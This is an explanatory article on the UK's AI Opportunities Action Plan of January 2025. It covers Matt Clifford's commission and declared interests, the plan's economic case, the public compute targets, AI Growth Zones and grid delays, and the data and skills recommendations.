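# The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025: how it was commissioned and what it proposed

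## The commission, the plan's argument and Starmer's launch speech

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is a set of 50 recommendations on how the United Kingdom could build and use more artificial intelligence. The technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote it for the Labour government that took office in July 2024. Ministers published it with a written response on 13 January 2025, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched it in a speech the same day. The recommendations cover supercomputers, data centres, visas, copyright, public procurement and a new state unit to back AI companies.

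Much of the plan concerns compute, which means both the processing power used to train and run AI models and the machines that supply it. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Clifford also wrote a good deal about frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. In early 2025, these came mostly from American-owned companies.

### Clifford and his brief

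Peter Kyle, the science secretary, announced the commission on 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election. His Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in that day's press release, *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*, that Clifford would deliver his recommendations in September and that a new AI Opportunities Unit would carry them out.

Clifford was already well known in Whitehall. He was co-founder and chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a venture capital firm, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research agency. He had also worked for the previous, Conservative government. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register of his posts and holdings, lists him as the prime minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit from August to November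 2023. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, governments discussed the dangers of frontier AI. The day after it ended, he joined the advisory board of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025.

His terms of reference, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), set four questions, all of which presuppose that more AI is desirable: how Britain could build an AI sector able to compete globally; how it could adopt AI to raise productivity and serve the government's five "missions"; how the state could use AI to change citizens' dealings with government; and how ministers could strengthen the things adoption depends on, such as data, infrastructure, procurement and regulation.

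Safety was not among the questions because Kyle was handling it separately. In a written statement the same day, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Kyle, 2024), he promised a law that would place requirements on the few developers of the most powerful models and give AISI a permanent legal footing.

Clifford reported to Kyle and DSIT officials supported him, which leaves some doubt about how far the text was his alone. In February 2025 an MP asked whether DSIT had requested changes to it. The AI minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the plan was an independent report and that Clifford had regularly updated ministers before submitting it, but she did not answer yes or no (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

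### Clifford's investments

The terms of reference also required officials to work with Clifford on any conflicts of interest. He held direct stakes in about 40 companies, including the AI firm Faculty, the defence company Helsing and the San Francisco Compute Company. Whatever his motives, advising the state to buy more AI could plausibly raise the value of holdings like these.

The senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed conditions for the review with Clifford. Asked under freedom of information law how many conflicts of interest officials had found, DSIT said in its *Response* (2024) that it held no total. It published his declaration online the same day, 10 October. According to DSIT's register, his appointment as lead reviewer had ended on 3 September.

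The published list was also incomplete. *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment fund*, a January 2025 article in the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, reported that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, a £40 million fund focused on AI, while he was writing the plan. Varun Chandra, by then Starmer's business adviser, had created the fund. According to openDemocracy, Chandra and Clifford co-chaired a Downing Street meeting with the heads of major AI companies on 15 August 2024. Clifford said the Hakluyt role was unpaid and that he had attended no board meetings and advised no AI company through it. He stepped down from the role in the week the newsletter began asking about it.

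Two months later the newsletter obtained a fuller list of Entrepreneur First's holdings, which Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* put at 449 technology companies. At least eight of the companies it had backed were involved in the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that favoured loosening copyright law for AI developers. The evidence establishes a failure by DSIT, which knew of Clifford's interests but kept many of them out of the public register. It withheld the details of Entrepreneur First's portfolio because it judged them commercially sensitive. The newsletter understood that Clifford had told the department about the Hakluyt role and his other interests, and none of the evidence shows that he changed a recommendation to benefit an investment.

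Clifford became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser on the day of the launch. *Matt Clifford* (Clark, 2025) described this as an unpaid, direct appointment. Under its conditions, he could not make new investments in AI or compute or take part in procurement decisions, and he had to try to sell his Faculty shares at no more than their price when he signed. He had sold them by February. His term was to run until January 2026, but he left at the end of July 2025. *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (Health Tech World, 2025) reported that he left for family reasons.

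The question of Clifford's interests arose again in September 2026, when he joined the American AI company Anthropic to run its international affairs and initially planned to stay on as chair of ARIA. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest". The science minister, McDonald (2026), told her in a letter that officials had known of the move since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August. Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September, four days after the job became public, and agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor.

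### From September to January

Ministers never gave a single reason for the delay. On 5 November, Kyle told a Lords hearing that the plan would come out "shortly" and that he was already preparing to respond to some of its recommendations (Science and Technology Committee, *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). On 3 December, he told MPs that the plan was tied to two reviews of the government's own digital services and that all three were nearing release together (Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024).

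A week later Clark told peers that Clifford's work was complete but she could not give a publication date. Her colleague Chris Bryant said ministers wanted their AI papers, including a copyright consultation, to come out "in a sensible order". The chair, Baroness Stowell, said in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Scaling up* (2024) session, "I do not really understand the delay."

According to the plan's footnotes, Clifford or his officials consulted several web sources on 15 October and one on 3 December, so drafting, or at least checking, continued well past the September deadline. The delay most likely came from a mixture of late editing, the time departments needed to agree a response to 50 recommendations, and a wish for an orderly launch.

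Money may also have been a factor. At the start of August 2024, about a week after Kyle appointed Clifford, BBC News reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* that the new government had dropped two Conservative promises. One was £800 million for an exascale supercomputer at Edinburgh University, able to perform a billion billion FLOP every second. The other was £500 million for the AI Research Resource, the publicly funded computers that researchers use for AI work. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

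Kyle denied having cancelled anything. He said in November that the project "did not exist in the first place" because nobody had allocated money to it, and he challenged critics to produce a single DSIT document confirming the funds. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) also reports his promise that DSIT's next plans for digital infrastructure would be "fully funded and fully costed". The Conservatives answered that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. This reply is weak because one year's underspend is not a budget for an £800 million machine. Still, ministers asked Clifford what compute Britain needed in the same fortnight that they withdrew the only large public proposals for supplying it.

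### The asymmetric bet

*AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) divides its recommendations unevenly among three parts. Thirty concern foundations (compute, data, skilled people and regulation). Nineteen concern adoption, chiefly by the public sector, which Clifford wanted to try out AI tools quickly and spread the ones that worked. The last part, on "homegrown AI", makes the plan's boldest claim, that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Its only recommendation is for a state unit that would take stakes in frontier companies.

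An argument about risk connects the parts of the plan. Clifford wrote that nobody can be sure what AI will look like in ten years, but that the dangers of investing too little seem much greater than those of investing too much. If Britain invests and progress slows, it will still benefit from today's tools, better infrastructure and a more skilled workforce, whereas if it holds back and progress continues, people elsewhere will make the decisions about science, technology and work. He called this a "crucial asymmetric bet".

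He put no numbers on it, but a hypothetical example shows the logic. Suppose that failing to invest would cost the country ten times as much as investing in vain. Investing then pays if its chance of success is better than one in eleven, which is why the argument can seem to hold at almost any odds. But success requires both that AI keeps advancing and that British spending secures a share of the gains that Britain would otherwise have missed. With an 80% chance of rapid progress and a 10% chance that the spending secures such a share, the combined chance is 8%, which is less than one in eleven, so investing would not be worthwhile.

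Clifford's assumption that AI would keep advancing fast has held up well, with capabilities continuing to rise quickly through 2025 and 2026, but he gave little evidence for it. He judged that experts "on balance" expected rapid progress, without citing a survey or other source. He also wrote that frontier models in 2024 used 10,000 times more computing power in training than those of 2019, and that a similar rise by 2029 was likely. That is more than sixfold growth a year. Yet in a footnote on public supercomputers, he assumed that compute needs would grow fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold over five years. He did not reconcile the two assumptions, which differ tenfold over that period.

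It is harder to show that Britain can capture the gains. Clifford counted DeepMind among the country's "local AI winners", but Google has owned it since 2014. His other examples of frontier strength in London were offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Such offices bring salaries, tax and expertise, but most of the profit and the final say over the models belong to owners in the United States. Clifford conceded that the market alone would not pay for a new challenger in the next two or three years, and he wanted the state to act more like Japan's industry ministry or Singapore's development board in the 1960s. The comparison is encouraging only if Britain can repeat what those bodies did, and he gave no reason to think it could beyond the strengths he had already listed.

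Nearly two years later, the campaigner Tom Darling objected that Clifford's move to Anthropic meant British start-ups would be competing against the man who was meant to champion them (Darling, 2026, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*). One person's change of job is poor evidence about a national economy, but it illustrates the pull of American companies, which the plan was supposed to offset.

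The 50 recommendations also vary greatly in how much would be lost if the plan proved wrong. Extra graduates and faster planning decisions are useful in almost any future. AI chips, however, lose value within a few years, and a stake in a failed frontier company may be worth nothing. Clifford gave no total cost for the plan, so a reader cannot tell how the spending would be split between the safe items and the risky ones.

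### The evidence for growth

The economic case relied on two large numbers, the first from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Kyle cited it with caveats when he commissioned the plan in July 2024. He said the effect would depend on how AI developed and spread, the gains might come gradually, and Britain "could ultimately" see productivity rise by up to 1.5% a year. The UK government's *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the press release for the launch, omitted the warning about gradual gains but kept the condition that the country "fully embraced" AI. It added that the gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade.

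The government did not show how it calculated the £47 billion. British GDP was just under £2.9 trillion in 2024, and 1.5% of that is about £43 billion, so £47 billion looks like the average amount that the maximum boost would add each year as the economy grew. Expressing the maximum in pounds adds no evidence that Britain would come near it.

The second number comes from Clifford, who wrote that adopting AI could grow the economy by an additional £400 billion by 2030. His source was *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a report by the consultancy Public First. He did not say who had paid for the report, which readers might have wanted to know because it was about one AI company's benefits to the country.

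The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If £400 billion means the extra size of the economy in 2030, it is about 14% of GDP. Productivity growing at the IMF's maximum rate would need roughly nine years to add that much, and Clifford allowed about five. If it means gains added up over several years, it requires far less growth, but he did not say which he meant. He also attached the figure to the use of AI in workplaces, which British firms can largely do with imported models, so it supports his chapter on adoption but gives little support to the claim that Britain must make frontier AI itself. Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist whose book on technology and great powers Clifford cited in a footnote about skills, argues that countries have gained more from spreading new technologies widely than from inventing them first.

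Some of the smaller claims have weaker evidence. Clifford wrote that AI assistants free up to 20% of an employee's time, and that drafting with AI can cut the time professional firms need to produce a document by 20% to 80%. The footnote to each claim is only "Business leader interviews, August 2024", with no names, number of interviews or method. The width of the second range suggests that the time saved depends on the document. Clifford gave better evidence on schools, citing a Department for Education technical report for a marking tool that reached 92% accuracy in a pilot on one year group's literacy work.

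### The launch

Starmer gave the speech at UCL East, University College London's campus in Stratford, according to Cube Technology's *PM's Plans To Boost AI Across The UK*. He began *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025) with Deb Kelly, a prison officer whose doctors had used AI to locate a blood clot when she had a stroke. He credited the Conservatives with founding AISI but said they had been wrong to "focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". His government would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". He promised to multiply public compute by twenty and to take forward all of Clifford's recommendations, although the government's response, published that day, agreed outright to only 47 of the 50, by the law firm Wiggin's count.

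He also announced £14 billion of private investment in data centres, £12 billion from the American builder Vantage Data Centers and £2 billion from the British company Nscale. A third firm, Kyndryl, planned up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool. The government described the money as "committed" by firms "following" the action plan, but both words overstate the case. Later in the same press release, it wrote only that Vantage "plans to invest", and the action plan can hardly have caused the firms' decisions, since it came out that day. The sum is better read as a measure of what developers already hoped to build in Britain, most of it under foreign ownership.

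The best-remembered line from the launch is that the plan "mainlines AI into the veins of this enterprising nation". According to the official transcript, which contains neither "mainline" nor "veins", Starmer did not say it. The transcript includes his asides, such as a joke about the darts player Luke Littler, so it seems to follow what he said on the day. The phrase comes from the main text of the government's press release, not from the passage quoting the prime minister. No 10 sent out the release on the Sunday evening, Fortune (2025) reported, so journalists had its wording before he spoke. A year later, City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) still attributed the promise to Starmer himself, a small mistake since his own office wrote the words.

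The industry welcomed the government's enthusiasm. The government's press release quoted Darren Hardman, head of Microsoft UK, calling the scale of ambition "exactly what's needed", alongside praise from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. Julian David of the trade body techUK was more positive about the ideas than about the detail, and wanted to see within six months how ministers would carry them out. The film director and peer Beeban Kidron criticised the government over whom it was listening to. She told the Guardian, in remarks quoted in Kobie's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, that ministers who listen only to those who stand to benefit from a policy will hear "that it is a great idea". She was objecting in particular to Clifford's view that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted work.

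## Public compute and AI Growth Zones

The first six recommendations concern compute. Clifford wanted the state to buy more supercomputers for researchers, help private companies build data centres faster, and produce a long-term plan for both within six months. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) came out in July, roughly on time, but its funding runs only to 2030, short of the ten-year commitment he had asked for.

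### Three kinds of compute

Clifford divided Britain's future compute supply into three types by ownership and location. Sovereign compute is owned or allocated by the public sector. Domestic compute is in Britain but privately owned. International compute is abroad, and British researchers use it through agreements with friendly countries or through EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership. Recommendation 6 asks for more such agreements, and by July 2025 DSIT had reported new collaborations with Canada and France.

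He expected sovereign compute to be "almost certainly" the smallest part, though he admitted there was no precise way to set the proportions. His reasons are mostly implicit in the uses he proposed for it: research on national priorities, training runs by academics and start-ups, and critical services when the market fails. Ordinary commercial use is much larger, and private firms will build the capacity for it because customers pay. DSIT made this explicit in the Roadmap, where it expected private infrastructure to supply the vast majority of capacity and most of the demand to come from inference, which means running trained models.

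A data centre in Wales counts as domestic compute even if its owner and customers are American. Britain gets jobs and investment from it but little say over who uses the chips. Clifford wrote that domestic compute would "ensure the UK's economic security". That is true only if British users can get access to it during a shortage, and he proposed no general way to guarantee this. The government response came closer to a guarantee at one site, Culham in Oxfordshire, where ministers wanted a private data centre to include dedicated capacity for the public sector.

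Recommendation 3, on access to the public machines, proposed "AIRR programme directors" who could quickly give large blocks of computing time to a few promising projects. Clifford took the idea from DARPA, the American military research agency, and from ARIA, which he chaired. There is a good technical case for large blocks, because training a big model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. A hundred teams with 1% of a machine each could adjust existing models, but none could train a large one from scratch. But a director who backs the wrong project wastes a lot of computing time, and people with good small projects wait longer.

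Ministers agreed to the recommendation but promised only "mission-focused plans" for allocation and did not mention directors. In the Roadmap, DSIT set up three tracks. The first is for short projects from a wide range of applicants. The second uses formal calls in priority fields such as fusion and medical research. The third reserves capacity for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, the state body that backs AI companies, and lets each decide how to use its share. DSIT's principle of "inclusivity, but not equality" is consistent with Clifford's preference for big projects, but DSIT gave the autonomy he wanted for individual directors to the two government bodies instead.

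### The twentyfold target

Recommendation 2 is to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford said this would not take twenty times the investment. In a footnote, he assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, will buy eight times more FLOP and need a quarter of the power.

He did not finish the calculation. Twenty divided by eight is 2.5, so the chips for a twentyfold AIRR would cost about two and a half times as much as those for the original. If the power saving applies to each FLOP (the footnote is ambiguous), the larger AIRR would use about five times as much electricity. The cost estimate is probably too low because it uses 2030 prices for every chip, although some would have to be bought earlier if the AIRR grows steadily, and because it excludes buildings and staff.

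In another footnote, he assumes that compute needs grow fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in five years. If so, an AIRR that had grown twentyfold would be about 50 times smaller relative to those needs than at the start. At the faster rate he gave for frontier training, 10,000-fold in five years, it would be about 500 times smaller. DSIT used the same 10,000-fold figure in the Roadmap as a forecast for the end of the decade.

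| Yearly growth in compute needs | Growth over five years | Size of a twentyfold AIRR relative to needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 20-fold | Unchanged |
| 4-fold (Clifford's footnote) | About 1,000-fold | About 1/50 |
| 6.3-fold (frontier training, 2019 to 2024) | 10,000-fold | 1/500 |

Clifford justified the expansion by saying that Britain needed to "run to stand still". On his own assumption about growth, a twentyfold increase covers a little over two years, so the AIRR would still fall behind.

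The target may still be worth meeting. Most academics are not trying to match the largest commercial models, and better algorithms let them do more with each FLOP. But Clifford also said that the expansion would let the AIRR train "multiple AI models a year", without saying how large they would be. If his growth assumption is right, these models will be much further from the frontier in 2030 than models trained on the same share of the AIRR would have been in 2025.

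### Machines and money

DSIT put the AIRR's capacity at 21 "AI exaFLOPS" (billion billion operations a second) in 2025 and set a target of 420 by 2030. These are the quick, low-precision operations that suit AI models. The figures cannot be compared with the single exaFLOP of the Edinburgh machine that ministers shelved in 2024, because that figure refers to high-precision scientific arithmetic.

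Nearly all present capacity comes from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. An unofficial online map, *UK public-sector AI compute*, attributes 21 AI exaFLOPS to Isambard-AI and one to Dawn, a machine at Cambridge. In its January 2026 progress update, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, the government cited Isambard-AI's launch in July 2025 as part of "already making good" on the twentyfold promise. That is generous, because Isambard-AI is the baseline for the promise and contributes nothing to the other 399 exaFLOPS.

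The first real addition was planned for Cambridge, where the government said it would increase capacity sixfold by spring 2026. If that means one exaFLOP became six, the AIRR has about 27 exaFLOPs at the end of 2026, or 6% of the 420-exaFLOP target. Its capacity would then have to double every year to reach the target by the end of 2030. Without the Cambridge expansion, it has 22 exaFLOPs. Neither total includes rented cloud capacity, for which DSIT earmarked up to £250 million.

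In January 2025, ministers promised to build a new supercomputer that would "at least double" the AIRR's capacity, and to settle its site and suppliers that year. The Cambridge expansion that the government reported a year later would increase capacity by only about a quarter.

The funding is also smaller than it can appear. In his foreword to the progress update, Starmer wrote that the government had committed £2 billion to expand compute twentyfold. According to the Roadmap, the £2 billion is an upper limit, and just over £1 billion of it is for the AIRR. techUK (2025) called the Roadmap a crucial step in delivering the £2 billion. DSIT did not expect annual spending to pass £300 million until 2029. Waiting makes some sense when chips keep getting better value, but researchers lack computing power in the meantime, and DSIT warned in July 2025 that most existing public systems would reach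 the end of their lives within 18 months. Ministers later added money for supercomputers through their 2026 AI sovereignty plan.

Up to £750 million of the £2 billion is for a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh, which will serve general science as well as AI. Clifford had left non-AI supercomputing out of his review but urged ministers to decide on it as soon as possible. They did so in the 2025 Spending Review, less than a year after dropping the £800 million exascale project. DSIT planned to bring the new machine online in 2027 but had extended the existing one, ARCHER2, only to November 2026, so scientists faced a gap between the two unless the department extended ARCHER2 again.

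### What a Growth Zone changes

Public compute would be only a small part of the total. For the rest, Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones (recommendation 4), areas where the state would help developers overcome the obstacles that delay the construction of large data centres.

A developer normally applies for planning permission to the local council, which can refuse it. Clifford wanted a streamlined approval process in the zones, and he suggested that ministers consider a separate planning class for data centres everywhere. In a zone, a developer gets government support with the application but still needs permission. The largest schemes can also use a national route, in which a minister decides instead of the council. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), covers the use of this route for data centres.

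Outside the zones, a developer who wants a grid connection joins a queue. Ministers promised the zones "enhanced access to power", and the government gave a new AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit the job of brokering power, planning and "offtake", meaning customers who commit to buying the computing capacity. Choosing sites with existing energy capacity also helps, which is why Clifford favoured post-industrial towns and coastal Scotland. DSIT wanted zones to generate low-carbon power on site as well, which would reduce what they need from the grid.

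The government offered discounts on electricity to zones in Scotland and North East England. Wind farms in the north often produce more electricity than the lines running south can carry, so a data centre there can use power that would otherwise go to waste.

Each zone also gets £5 million to help local businesses adopt AI.

None of these measures adds much electricity by itself. If a zone moves up the queue but the grid does not grow, another customer waits longer. Ministers set up an AI Energy Council to advise on supply. The science and energy secretaries co-chair it, and its members come from the AI and energy industries. In reply to recommendation 5, on sustainability and security, the government said it was placing zones near "renewable power such as the new Small Modular Reactors in North Wales". These reactors are nuclear, so they are low-carbon but not renewable, and they have not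 been built yet. On security, the government reported a new research programme on secure AI computing, run by DSIT, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre.

### Culham and the other zones

Ministers chose Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), as the first zone. Clifford had suggested it because it has land and a large power supply. Ministers said they would look for a private partner from spring 2025 to build one of the country's largest data centres there, starting at 100 megawatts (MW) and growing to 500 MW. Any deal also had to help the local area and UKAEA's work on fusion energy.

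A year later Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle as science secretary, listed Culham among the zones "already launched" in *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (2026). Neither the speech nor the progress update's account of the zones names a partner or gives a capacity for Culham, and neither indicates that a data centre is operating there. UKAEA has a research supercomputer called SUNRISE, which is distinct from the commercial site. UKAEA's *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) describes work to link SUNRISE to a system at an American fusion laboratory.

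By the end of January 2026 there were five zones: Culham, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland. The government said they were generating £28.2 billion of investment and creating more than 15,000 jobs. But in her speech that month Kendall had credited the first four alone with £100 billion of investment and more than 10,000 jobs. Neither source explains the difference, but adding Lanarkshire could not have lowered the investment total, so the two figures must count different things. One may cover firm plans and the other long-term hopes.

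Even the lower figure consists largely of plans. The same progress update reported no capacity in operation at any of the zones and listed taking them "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) reported in August that Lanarkshire had since gained a £300 million investment and a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell, and that the zone would support more than 3,400 jobs.

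DSIT forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times the country's entire data centre capacity in 2025. It wanted each major zone to be able to supply at least 500 MW by then, and one of them more than 1 GW. If all five zones met these targets, they would provide about 3 GW in total. The other half would have to come from more zones or from sites outside them.

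### The grid queue and Loughton

Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that electricity demand with contracted offers from grid companies rose from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025. Data centres accounted for at least 80 GW of the total, about thirteen times the capacity DSIT thought necessary. Many of these projects will never be built, but while they are in the queue they can delay projects that would go ahead.

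In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed to charge large data centres a commitment fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. They would get it back once the connection went live and lose it if they left the queue early. For a 500 MW site, the fee would be roughly £119 million to £356 million. A deposit of that size should put off speculators, but it favours rich companies over small ones and would not in itself add any new power lines.

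One delayed project is in Loughton, Essex, where the British company Nscale pledged £2 billion for a data centre, the same amount as its share of the £14 billion that Starmer announced with the action plan. In September 2025 Microsoft said it would work with Nscale on Britain's largest supercomputer there, with more than 23,000 Nvidia GPUs. The site was to start at 50 MW and might grow to 90 MW. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) estimates that 90 MW, used continuously, would match the consumption of about 315,000 typical homes.

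Nscale expected power by the end of 2026, but grid officials then told it to expect none until the 2030s. Microsoft withdrew from the data centre project in October 2026. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that the decision "relates to a single site". Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said it would still build the data centre and look for other sources of power.

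Loughton is outside the five zones, so its failure to get power is not a failure of the zone policy, but it does suggest that Clifford was right to treat faster power as central. The published accounts of Microsoft's exit all point to electricity, although Nscale also has financial problems, having lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million. Microsoft was still working with Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and Nscale had disclosed agreements with it worth $44 billion.

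### Objections and the government's reply

Opposition to the plans grew during 2026 among people living near proposed sites, as Carbonez (2026) reported in *Britain's Data Center Boom Meets Growing Resistance*. Residents of Bideford, Devon, protested in September against an AI data centre that would cover 850 acres.

In August the Green Party called for the government to "put the brakes" on new data centres. Ministers answered that there should be no "blank cheque for Big Tech" and that developers must plan for clean power and responsible water use. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, replied that Big Tech would get exactly that blank cheque without urgent action. In Hegarty's *Foxglove comment on UK Green Party’s call* (2026), she said that one very large site could need a gigawatt, as much as millions of homes, and would bring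 millions of tonnes of climate pollution. The pollution depends heavily on the power source, so the search for alternatives to the grid at places like Loughton matters. On-site gas would avoid the queue for a grid connection but add emissions.

Critics also doubt the job projections. Stan (2026), in *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*, reported a study by the think tank Verdant, which found that new data centres would create a quarter of the jobs that techUK had projected. Loughton gives this finding some support. Nscale's £2 billion investment there would bring 250 permanent jobs, or one for every £8 million. At that rate, the £28.2 billion claimed for the zones would produce about 3,500 permanent jobs, compared with the government's total of 15,000. One site is a weak basis for a national estimate, but the government's total may include construction work, so many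 of those jobs could be temporary.

Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, refused in September to back a pause. His government responded more fully in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published with the October Budget. It repeated the 6 GW figure, now as what Britain needs to protect its national interest, and set tests for developers. They should pay for the energy costs they create, agree a plan for local investment, limit their use of public water, create lasting jobs and apprenticeships, and strengthen national security. New sites should also achieve a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means cooling and everything else can use at most 30% as much electricity as the computers.

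The Treasury argued that data centres could help lower household bills by spreading the fixed costs of the energy system over more users. This works only if data centres pay more into the system than it costs to supply them. The discounts for northern zones make that harder, unless they reflect savings from using power close to where it is generated.

The tests are compulsory only for "strategic" data centres that want extra government help. Other developers are encouraged to meet them, and existing planning and environmental law still applies to everyone. In early November the growth minister said that building would continue because data centres were "essential infrastructure" (Chen 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). Days later the chancellor, John Healey, warned against a "free-for-all" but was ready to back the projects if they brought community benefits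 and helped to build public trust (Jarvis 2026, *John Healey says “we have to develop more data centres”*).

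## The National Data Library, talent and the sovereign AI unit

AI developers also need training data, skilled staff and money. Recommendations 7 to 13 of the action plan concern data, and 14 to 22 concern talent. Recommendation 50 is for a state unit that could invest in AI companies and offer them data and talent.

### Opening public data

The National Data Library is the government's programme for opening public-sector data to researchers and firms. Labour had promised it before the 2024 election, so Clifford's task was to suggest what it should contain. He argued that data is especially valuable when it holds new insights and developers have not yet used it in training. Companies have already copied much of the public web, so hospital scans or official records could improve a model in ways that more web pages would not.

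Matt Clifford wanted officials to start by identifying at least five "high-impact" public datasets, taking account of economic and social value, privacy, national security and public trust. He also wanted them to decide what new data to collect, invite proposals from researchers and companies, and pay for new datasets. One of his models was UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from half a million volunteers.

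Recommendation 10 pairs data with compute. A start-up that won time on a public supercomputer would also get access to data it could not easily find elsewhere, which would give it a reason to settle in Britain. The combination is sensible because many countries can offer computing time, but only Britain has the NHS's records.

Ministers agreed to recommendations 7 to 12, but in the government response they gave all six the same answer, that DSIT would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation" and publish details by summer 2025.

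In the 2025 Spending Review, ministers gave the library over £100 million. The government and Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, committed up to £600 million to a Health Data Research Service, which is meant to give researchers a single secure route to regional and national health records. According to the January 2026 progress update, the service's chief executive, Melanie Ivarsson, was appointed only that month. By then the government had published guidance on preparing datasets for AI and opened its first call for data proposals. It had also given £8 million to OpenBind, a consortium building a dataset of molecular structures for drug discovery. That dataset is the clearest example of the new data Clifford wanted.

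It is unclear whether five public datasets are open to AI developers at the end of 2026. In January, ministers said they had "begun to unlock" such datasets and gave two examples. The Health Data Research Service, a service for accessing data, was still appointing its leaders. The AI Education Content Store, a collection of curriculum and assessment material that should make AI tools more accurate for teachers, was still in development. The target is easy to meet formally, because Clifford asked officials only to identify five datasets that they would "seek to make available".

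Recommendation 13 was to create a copyright-cleared collection of British media that could be licensed to AI developers worldwide. Clifford suggested possible partners such as the BBC, the British Library and the Natural History Museum. In June 2025 ministers instead announced the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where cultural institutions can sell or license digitised material. By January 2026 it was in a pilot with 12 institutions, including the Natural History Museum, the National Archives and the Royal Armouries. Institutions can keep more control over their terms in a marketplace, but a developer may need several deals to get what Clifford's single dataset would have supplied in one. Demand will also depend on copyright law, because few developers will pay for material they can lawfully copy for free.

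### Privacy and public trust

The main objection to opening public data is that people gave it to the state for other purposes. NHS records cover the whole lives of millions of patients, who gave the information to their doctors and may not want AI companies to use it.

The Open Data Institute, a non-profit that had contributed to Clifford's review, broadly supported his ideas for the library. But it wrote on the day of the launch that the plan did not address the need to combine technical safeguards with public oversight. It also wanted more detail on how people affected by AI would shape the library's design.

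The proposed safeguards were mainly technical. Clifford suggested synthetic data, artificial records that keep the statistical patterns of the real ones but describe no real patient. Ministers promised "strong privacy-preserving safeguards" for the library and secure environments for sensitive health data. In such environments, researchers typically analyse records on a protected system and take away only their results. The ODI also favoured federated learning, in which developers send a model to each dataset for training, so the records never leave the organisation that holds them.

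These methods reduce the risk of a leak, but synthetic data can lose the rare cases that matter most in medicine, and synthetic data that closely matches the original may still reveal something about real people. No technique can determine who should profit from the records or which uses patients would accept. Those questions need the kind of public involvement that the ODI found missing.

### Training more specialists

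Clifford wanted Britain to train tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030. His source for the shortage was "internal DSIT estimates", which readers could not check. He also admitted that existing figures were "imprecise and outdated", since the last government-funded survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020. Recommendation 14 therefore asked ministers to measure the gap properly.

The target is less ambitious than it sounds. In 2022, 46,000 students graduated from AI-related courses in Britain, more than in any other European country. A 10% rise would add about 23,000 graduates over five years, though some would take other jobs or move abroad. Clifford also wanted apprenticeships, further education and more women in the field, who held only 22% of its jobs.

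The government's most prominent skills figures are for courses that may help offices use AI tools but will produce few people who can build them. With industry partners, it had delivered over a million of these free AI courses by January 2026, towards a goal of giving 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. TechGrad, a scholarship scheme for undergraduates in AI and related fields, is closer to what Clifford meant. It was recruiting up to 350 students for 2026, and ministers planned to support up to 900 a year from 2026/27. Even if all 900 were new students each year, the scheme would have taken only about 3,600 by 2030, so most of the extra specialists would have to come from ordinary growth in university courses.

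Clifford also proposed an elite scholarship, comparable to the Rhodes, for a first group of 100 students from Britain and abroad. He suggested finding them among winners of international mathematics and informatics competitions. Ministers created the Spärck scholarships, which pay the fees and living costs of "hundreds" of master's students at nine British universities. That is more students than Clifford proposed, but he had also wanted to include undergraduates.

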